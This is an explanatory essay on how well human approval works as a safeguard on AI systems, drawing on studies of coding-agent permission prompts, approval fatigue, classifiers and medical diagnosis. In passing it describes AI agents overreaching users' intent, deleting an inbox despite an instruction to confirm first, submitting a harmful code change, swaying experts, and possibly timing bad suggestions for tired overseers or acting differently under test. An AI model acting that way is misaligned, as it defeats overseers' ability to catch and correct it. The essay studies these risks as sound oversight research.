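# Is the human in the loop a meaningful safeguard? People who carry out what an AI suggests

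## What a person in the loop is meant to add, and when they become a proxy

A human in the loop is an arrangement in which an AI system's output takes effect only after a person approves it or carries it out. Hospitals, armies and software companies use such arrangements, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three origins. In aviation, the human is an operator who steps in to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human is a person who authorises a grave act, and in machine learning, a user whose corrections help to train the model. Claims that an AI system is safe because of a human in the loop rely on the operator and the authoriser. Both can be called overseers, meaning people whose approval or action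 should stop bad outputs.

Suppose an AI system in an accounts office suggests paying a supplier's €48,000 invoice into a bank account that was added to the supplier's file last week. Ruth phones the supplier on the old number and compares the invoice with the order before she releases the money. Daniel checks the name and the amount, sees nothing odd and approves the payment. Ines releases whatever the system marks as ready, as her manager told her to. If the invoice is genuine, all three make the same payment, and the log shows the same human approval for each. If a fraudster set up the new account, Ruth probably stops the payment, Daniel stops it only if the forgery is crude, and Ines lets it through.

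### What the person should supply

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons a policymaker might want a person in the loop, including correcting errors, keeping a system going (or shutting it down) in an emergency, and justifying its decisions. Policymakers rarely say which reasons they have in mind, and unless they do, nobody can judge whether the person is doing any good.

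Most people would first say that a person is in the loop to catch errors. This is difficult because an office usually buys an AI system that does the task better or faster than its staff, then asks the same staff to notice when the system goes wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give medical diagnosis as a typical example in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Human checking can still help, because recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the work, and a person may be able to get a fact that the machine lacks, as Ruth can by picking up the phone, even without special skill with invoices.

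Sterz and colleagues also report the hope that people will consider ethics and social norms when making a decision, and will judge unusual cases better than a machine does. An overseer might hold back a correct demand for repayment because the debtor has just gone into hospital. A person's slowness also limits the damage that one fault can do in an hour and leaves time for a warning to arrive, whereas a machine can issue a thousand payments while Ruth is dialling. Managers tend to see this slowness as a drawback, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price list it among the ways a mixed system can go wrong.

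The person can also answer for the result, even when they have stopped thinking about it. Ines catches no errors, makes no judgment and adds perhaps a second of delay, but her name is on the payment. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give a naval example. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. In the mode the captain had chosen, the ship's new navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it. It showed which station had control in type so small that neither of two helmsmen saw that the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers.

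A person's name in a log is therefore a poor measure of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent.

### Three arrangements

How much a person can change depends first on how the designers connect them to the machine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models this connection as an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that follows fixed rules but at certain points sends a question to an outside source, here a person, and continues with the answer. The person's role counts only if the program makes a "real query", meaning that different answers send the program down different paths and those paths do not all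 lead to the same set of possible outputs. The power to halt the program does not count, because halting produces no output.

Their example is a route planner and the driver of a car. Under trivial monitoring, the driver types in a start and a destination, and the planner displays one route, which the driver can only accept or reject. Under endpoint action, the driver makes one real choice at the end, picking from several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient". In an involved interaction, the driver types only that they want to visit a sibling. The planner prompts the driver for when they are travelling, processes the answer, then prompts for when they have to be there, what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming along, with earlier answers determining later questions. It may end by displaying a route, or by advising the driver to take the train or to go on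 another day, closer to the sibling's birthday.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question shows the person a little of what the program is doing, and gives them a chance to catch a fault before the final output and to apply their own values. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ routes, but a driver can answer twenty questions and can't read a list of a million routes. However, answering many questions can tire the person, and after a failure nobody can easily tell which of the many small inputs led to it. The questions can also be a facade if the program ignores the answers.

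This ranking suits the driver's autonomy better than it suits safety. Someone who can only refuse has very little say in where they go, but refusing may be enough to avoid a disaster, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves call the power to halt a crucial safety role. Ruth's job is trivial monitoring in their sense, yet she stops the fraud, while a person in a long involved interaction may accept every answer the machine proposes. The arrangement determines what a person could change, but whether they will change it depends on the person and the working conditions.

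### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet. The first is the power to intervene, meaning that the overseer can take some action that really changes the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does a workplace that routinely disregards the overseer's objections; Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". The second is epistemic access, which is enough knowledge, though not necessarily perfect knowledge, of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would avert it. The third is self-control, which an overseer lacks if they have not slept, or if the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions. The overseer has to want to reduce the risk, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of approvals may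 not.

On this account, power, understanding and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what happens, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So if her manager would overrule any refusal, Ines has no real power to stop the fraud and is not morally responsible for failing to stop it, regardless of what the log records.

Several of these conditions failed at once in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian in the United States. An employee sat at the wheel to brake or steer if something went wrong. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the crash from the official investigation. The employee had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and spent the last six seconds looking down, allegedly at a phone. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Its programmers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside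 a marked crossing, and for the next four seconds it classified the pedestrian variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The employee took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the pedestrian died.

Criminal and civil liability fell on the employee. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning, so calling the employee a mere scapegoat would be too generous. But Uber had designed a job that required someone to hover their hands over a steering wheel, without touching it, for as long as the car drove well. The employee could intervene at any time, but the design made it harder to stay attentive enough to know when to do so.

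### A test for being a proxy

A proxy is a person who follows the AI's suggestion whatever it is, so their own judgement no longer affects the outcome. The test is whether they would have acted differently had the suggestion been bad. Ruth would have, and Ines would not. Daniel would refuse an invoice for €48 million but approve a good forgery, and most overseers are probably like him. A person can thus be a real check on obvious errors but a proxy for subtle ones, so anyone who claims that human oversight makes a system safe should say which errors they mean.

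What the person privately thinks does not enter into it. Someone who sees that a suggestion is bad and carries it out anyway, because refusing would cost them their job, is as much a proxy as someone who never looked. Frequent agreement is weak evidence too, since a good overseer of a good system will agree nearly all the time. (European courts and regulators face a version of this problem when they decide whether a clerk's part in an automated decision counts.)

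The proxy test goes one step beyond the real query of Chiodo and colleagues. A query is real if a different answer from the person would change the output, and the person passes the proxy test if a bad suggestion would change their answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar counterfactual, called tracking, which philosophers use in writing about "meaningful human control". A system tracks a person's reason if a different reason would change its behaviour. The proxy test instead concerns how the person responds to the machine's mistakes.

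Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to estimate how much the person, as opposed to the automation, contributes to outcomes on average across the situations they will meet. When they applied the model to autonomous weapons, the human share was often low even where designers had given the human major functions. This can happen when an operator has full authority to override the machine but gets all their information from it, and so has little basis for deciding when to override it. The model assumes known and unchanging probabilities, which real deployments seldom offer, so it is better suited to comparing designs than to judging a particular operator.

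Psychology has an older use of the word "proxy", in which someone else acts for the person. Bandura's *Agency* distinguishes proxy agency from individual and collective agency. People exercise proxy agency when they influence others who have the resources, knowledge and means to act on their behalf, as a client does by hiring a lawyer. The roles are reversed when an AI makes a suggestion and a person acts, speaks or signs on the basis of it. The AI doesn't need aims of its own for this to happen. A driver who follows a satellite navigator's faulty route into a river has been the proxy of a program that has none. A single act can also involve both kinds of proxy. Someone who has a chatbot write a letter of complaint is using it as a proxy, and if they then send the letter unread, they are also the chatbot's proxy.

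The software developer Simon Willison (2026) shared Niklas Gruhn's term "meat proxy" for people who paste AI output to their colleagues without reading it. Willison advises people to read and check the output, then answer in their own words, because rewriting it is fair evidence that they checked it. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* also raises the worry that AI agents will recruit people to act as sensors and bear liability.

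### Approval rate and catch rate

From outside, nobody can watch an overseer's judgement at work, but anyone with the log can count refusals. The approval rate is the share of all AI suggestions that the overseer lets through. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong suggestions that the overseer stops. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are harmful, *f* the share of good suggestions that the overseer wrongly refuses, and *c* the catch rate. The approval rate *a* is then

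*a* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*)

where the left-hand product is the good suggestions that pass and the right-hand product is the harmful ones that pass.

Say the system in the accounts office suggests 1,000 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent, so *p* is 0.01. Ruth refuses 30 of them: all 10 frauds, and 20 genuine invoices that she could not confirm. Her *c* is 1 and her *f* is 20/990, or about 0.02. Her colleague Peter knows that the manager likes to see some refusals, so he refuses 30 payments at random. On average he stops 0.3 frauds, and his *c* and *f* are both 0.03. The formula gives 0.99 × 970/990 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.97 for Ruth, and 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.97 for Peter.

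| Overseer | Payments refused | Frauds stopped | Genuine payments refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30 | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Peter | 30 | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% | 3% |
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The approval rate does put an upper limit on the catch rate, which cannot exceed (1 − *a*)/*p* because *f* cannot fall below zero. An overseer who refuses only 5 of the 1,000 payments has stopped at most half of the frauds, and one who refuses nothing has stopped none. But once an overseer refuses at least as many suggestions as there are harmful ones, the limit no longer rules anything out, and an approval rate like 97% is compatible with catching all of the harmful suggestions or none of them.

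The catch rate alone can also mislead. If Peter refused half of all payments at random, he would stop half of the frauds, but also 495 genuine payments. Ruth differs from Peter in the gap between *c* and *f*. Peter is not strictly a proxy, since he does refuse some payments, but his decisions don't depend on whether a payment is fraudulent, so he is little better than Ines as a safeguard.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells bad from good, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem they require before they refuse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI oversight, in a study where the overseers are themselves language models. It calls rejected errors "hits" and rejected correct answers "false alarms", which correspond to *c* and *f*. *Beyond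 AI advice* (2026) reverses the labels, so that a hit is the acceptance of correct advice. It counts only cases in which a person's initial decision differed from the AI's recommendation, which is sensible because someone who had already reached the same answer has not deferred to the AI. Many experiments report less, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes the usual focus on accuracy and agreement with the AI because neither measure shows whether the system's design has changed how much evidence people require.

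In practice, *c* is much harder to measure than *a*. The office knows which payments it refused, but it learns of a missed fraud only when the real supplier complains. The direct way to measure *c* is to plant suggestions known to be bad and count how many the overseer stops.

### Automation bias and rare disasters

Overseers who begin like Ruth may end up like Daniel through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Sterz and colleagues use a common definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias grows when the system performs well. If the system is right 999 times in 1,000, it is rational for Daniel to give his attention to other work, and if nothing bad follows for a while, he may settle into what the psychologists Parasuraman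 and Manzey called "learned carelessness". *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research that found the bias even where a person kept formal authority over the final decision. Mitchell and colleagues add Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared when the machine fails.

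People also make the opposite error of overriding systems that were right, which raises *f*. But Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated errors. Training that exposes people to such errors can help, though its benefits are inconsistent.

For catastrophic risks the catch rate has to be extremely high because, although harmful suggestions are rare, one may be enough. If one suggestion in 100,000 would be disastrous, an overseer who reviews a million will meet about ten of them. With a catch rate of 0.9, and if each miss is independent of the others, the probability of letting at least one through is 65%. With a catch rate of 0.99 it is still almost 10%. Developers cannot count on removing these suggestions beforehand. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use,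 so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A novice who follows such instructions is also a human in the loop, and carries out the physical steps that the model cannot. Proposed tool AI, which would display advice and take no action itself, would still leave a novice able to do this. The assumption that misses are independent is also optimistic. A system that chose its outputs for their effects could hold back a bad suggestion until the overseer was tired, and a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would then be too high.

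## Developers approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is a program built around a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on the developer's computer until it finishes a task. The developer may have to approve its actions dozens or hundreds of times a day, so programming is a good place to see how overseers behave. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

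### What the developer sees

In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that edit files, access the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, for example to delete a folder). It shows the developer the proposed action and waits for them to allow or refuse it. The developer can also choose "don't ask again", which lets similar commands run without a prompt.

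When an agent installs a downloaded package, the approval prompt may show only `python3 setup.py`. Developers often run such commands, but this one executes whatever code is in the file, none of which appears in the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by, with a few reports involving both. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it examined.

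A longer approval prompt would not always help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. The same command to delete a folder is harmless if a copy exists elsewhere and disastrous if not. Judged by Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, the prompt gives the developer plenty of power to intervene but little of the knowledge needed to use it well.

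### How developers answer

People who approve many requests in a row tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, while users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise in approvals, and better agents could have caused it as easily as less careful users. Under the approval-rate formula, neither approval rate is enough to determine the catch rate.

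The number of people who have switched prompts off is more worrying. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% the rule covered every shell command. Another 43% had exempted a whole programming language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. About 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where an agent can do little damage, but outside one, users can't stop harmful commands they are never shown.

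For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If people do check those requests carefully, little is lost when they approve harmless commands without reading them.

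### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also put the same commands through its automated classifier, a second language model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead.

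The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the tester and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
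| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had acted as a second check behind the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so whatever made a command look harmless to the classifier seems to have made it look harmless to the testers too.

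A long session may contain more than one dangerous command. If an overseer catches each with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − *cⁿ*. For two and three commands, this is 98.2% and 99.7% at the testers' catch rate, and 20.8% and 29.5% at the classifier's. Independence is a strong assumption, because some people are more careful than others. If 13.6% of testers would refuse every dangerous command and the rest would refuse none, the chance would stay at 86.4% however many commands there were. Each tester saw only one, so the experiment can't distinguish these cases, but in both, human overseers would probably let a dangerous command through.

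Testers' catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report randomizing the timing of the swap, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. A well-timed break might bring the catch rate back to 17%, but human approval would still be a very poor safeguard.

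Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so readers cannot tell whether the testers were recognizing dangerous commands or refusing at random, like the accounts clerk with payments. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts in ordinary work. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, they were barely distinguishing safe commands from dangerous ones by the end of a long session.

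### How far the result carries

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A larger doubt is that testers may not behave like developers. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it, which probably made them less careful, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect.

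Anthropic also does not say how it chose the commands. The classifier's instructions already list more than twenty kinds of action to block, and a test made up of similar actions would overstate its accuracy. In March, Anthropic tried an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic said then that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In its August announcement, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

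The company also gains from longer unattended runs. According to the same announcement, business customers who use auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most prompts, produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and auto mode makes it more practical to leave new models running for hours. Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But he notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

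Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use, which are consistent with it but add little. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and developers may stay in manual mode because their work is riskier. The percentages also depend on which sessions the monitoring flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 24 in each ended in serious harm the user had not explicitly requested. If the monitoring flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous.

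People did much better in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and still let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants also had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long run of safe ones. The overreach in Yan's study was also milder. Most people approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, which some of them may well have wanted, but only a fifth approved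 a public post announcing that the user was away. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters, but a catch rate of 13.6% evidently doesn't hold in every setting.

### Why plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code users reject plans thirteen times as often as they reject single commands. A plan usually comes before the work starts, when the developer still has the goal in mind and has not yet answered many approval prompts. It is also written in ordinary language, so the developer can compare it with what they meant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts plans and side-by-side views of file changes among the most informative things that products ask users to approve.

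The 39% does not measure how often developers catch bad plans, though, because they may reject a plan when they would simply prefer a different library or a smaller change. A plan is more likely than a single command to differ from what they want in such ways. Rejecting a plan is also a routine part of the work, since the agent comes back with a better version, whereas refusing a command in the middle of a task may only delay it. A sound plan does not guarantee sound commands, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would go on to do.

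Even people who think hard about an agent's proposals may end up adopting its preferences. In an Anthropic study from October 2026, which the Romanian news agency Mediafax describes in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers had the agent argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence, and those who had already stated the opposite preference switched in 60% of cases. This suggests that a developer can reject two plans out of five and still let the agent settle many of the choices in a plan they approve. Both options in the study were defensible, though, so deferring did little harm, and the study does not show that the analysts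 would have accepted a bad one.

### What is left for the person once a classifier approves

Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode. Edits inside the project go ahead without review, and a classifier decides whether to allow most other actions that could do damage. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the person for approval.

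Most commands therefore take effect without anyone's approval, and for those the person is no longer in the loop. They still set the task and the limits beforehand. This matters because, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (the pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The developer knows what they meant, but nobody asks them in auto mode, so their knowledge only helps if they wrote it down first. Even a written instruction may not be enough. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. Claude Code also has deny rules, which the program enforces in every mode, whatever the model does.

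A person can also watch the agent and interrupt it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose over the same range from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works well when an agent goes wrong gradually, but a deletion finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

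The remaining safeguard is human review of finished work. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent submitted a harmful change to a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* says a human maintainer caught and rejected it. AISI warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Unlike someone answering their sixtieth prompt, a maintainer reviewing a stranger's contribution knows the project, has a reason to be suspicious and can spend hours on it. Reviewers may not take such care over their own agents' output. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which pull requests written partly by AI went through faster than purely human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Final review also comes too late to stop anything the agent did along the way, such as sending data to an outside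 server. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that as people stop supervising each step, checking shifts to the software around the model. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly described the monitoring records, but only 6 clearly described the points at which someone could stop an action, and only 2 how to recover from a bad one. Undocumented controls may exist, but outsiders cannot assess them.

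### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of agents for most of this. The user of a coding agent has to authorise its steps, check their accuracy and foresee their consequences while trying to get their own work done. They have to judge all this from a long stream of reasoning, tool calls and file changes that arrives faster than anyone can read it. The user also loses practice, as Bainbridge observed of operators in general. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

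Approvals can also create a feedback loop. Companies train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how frequently users approve their actions. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident, fluent summary than one that lists awkward details. If the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour outputs that are easy to approve over those that are easy to check, even if nobody intends this, and the next reviewer will have even less information to judge by.

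Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about fatigue. The claim about lost skill relies largely on evidence from other kinds of AI-assisted work and on developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, not an observation.

To make human approval a better safeguard, companies that build coding agents could present a whole unit of work as one set of changes, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and leave only the remaining decisions to a person. They could also require reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Organisations that use the agents could rotate staff, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, and make sure that whoever approves the work does not benefit from approving it.

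Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also argue that better explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because users rarely study explanations in detail and doing so takes attention they are already short of. They reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because it assumes advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

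Anthropic's experiment raises a harder objection, because even an imperfect classifier beat the reviewers by a factor of six. Breaks and rotations address only the fall from 17% to 5%. Changing what reviewers see could address more of the problem, and the results with plain-language prompts give some reason to think it would help. It could also be combined with a classifier.

Giving people fewer prompts may not be enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending them every risky action can be less safe than sending them a selection. Yan's experiment with real people complicates this result. A second group of 35 participants set standing rules in advance, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. They approved 67% of the overreach that came up in prompts, compared with 40% in the group prompted about every action. Yan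 did not assign every member of the second group at random, and their rules determined which prompts they saw, so the gap may come partly from how the study was set up. Still, there is no sign that they reviewed the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Planting known errors

An employer could check whether its developers are paying attention the way airports check baggage screeners. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of prohibited items into the X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. This measures the screener's catch rate during ordinary work. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. The EU also limits screening to 20 minutes at a time, although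 researchers know little about how performance changes in that time.

Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for agents, calling the planted commands "canaries", and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining. Permission prompts suit the method well, because a company can change the text of a prompt without running anything, as Anthropic did. The main difficulty is sample size. If a developer's true catch rate is 50%, ten planted commands will measure it with a standard error of 16 percentage points, and a hundred will reduce that to 5 points. A developer who sees 100 prompts a day, with one in every 200 planted, would need 200 working days to see a hundred planted commands, so an employer could judge a team much sooner than an individual.

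Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Screeners miss more when real threats are rare, and frequent planted ones keep them looking, so a good score reflects how people perform while the planting continues. Developers might instead learn to assume that an alarming command is probably another test. The employer would also have to count refusals of safe commands. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to raise their scores. Planted errors can include only the kinds somebody thought of, and if they are more obvious than the agent's real mistakes, the measured catch rate will be too high. Auto mode leaves few prompts in which to plant errors, so the employer would have to plant them in finished code sent for review and make someone responsible for removing them before the code is used.

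## Physicians deciding with an AI's diagnosis in front of them

Physicians who read an AI's diagnosis know how to diagnose patients themselves and have the authority to reject the AI's answer. If expertise makes people better overseers, physicians should catch more of an AI's mistakes than developers who click through permission prompts.

### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 participants an AI that got steadily worse. Eighteen were final-year medical students, and the rest were physicians ranging from residents to chief doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with the AI's recommendation and a picture of the sound on the screen. They had read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate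 in validation.

The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the recommendations by hand so that the AI was right on nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because every recommendation in the last block was wrong, 58% is also their catch rate. That is only slightly better than chance, since there were only two possible answers and guessing would have caught half of the wrong recommendations. Comparing it directly with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers therefore makes the physicians look better than they were.

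After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Most went through ten wrong recommendations in a row without realising that anything had changed, though they were not told during the trials which of their answers were right and had to detect the failure from the recordings alone.

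In the first block the physicians made the opposite mistake and rejected correct recommendations. The AI alone would have scored 90%, but the physicians, who made the final decision, scored 81%. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they accepted the one wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The physicians missed the first standard in the first block and the second standard in every later block.

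### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar for people who review coding agents. Someone who has already thought about a case should be able to treat the AI's answer as a second opinion.

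Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help physicians catch its mistakes. In the last block, those who did so caught 52% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 65% among those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, this gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the technique may not have made things worse. But there was no sign of the clear improvement that Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

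This group answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the study also shows how the advice affected them. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so neither tiredness nor the mismatched pictures can explain much of the decline. From the second block onwards, physicians were less accurate with the AI's advice than this group was without it, which means some of them gave up correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI, though they call this finding exploratory.

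A laboratory study of this size can show that trained people sometimes miss a complete failure of the AI, but not how often this would happen in a hospital. Physicians at the bedside can examine the patient and look at other test results, which should make errors easier to catch. But they are also busier, and real faults are usually subtler than an AI that is wrong every time. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined two kinds of malfunction, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The number of students is a lesser concern because experience made no measurable difference to the results.

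### Wrong advice from language models

The heart-sound AI gave a one-word verdict. A language model also gives reasons, which could make its mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive.

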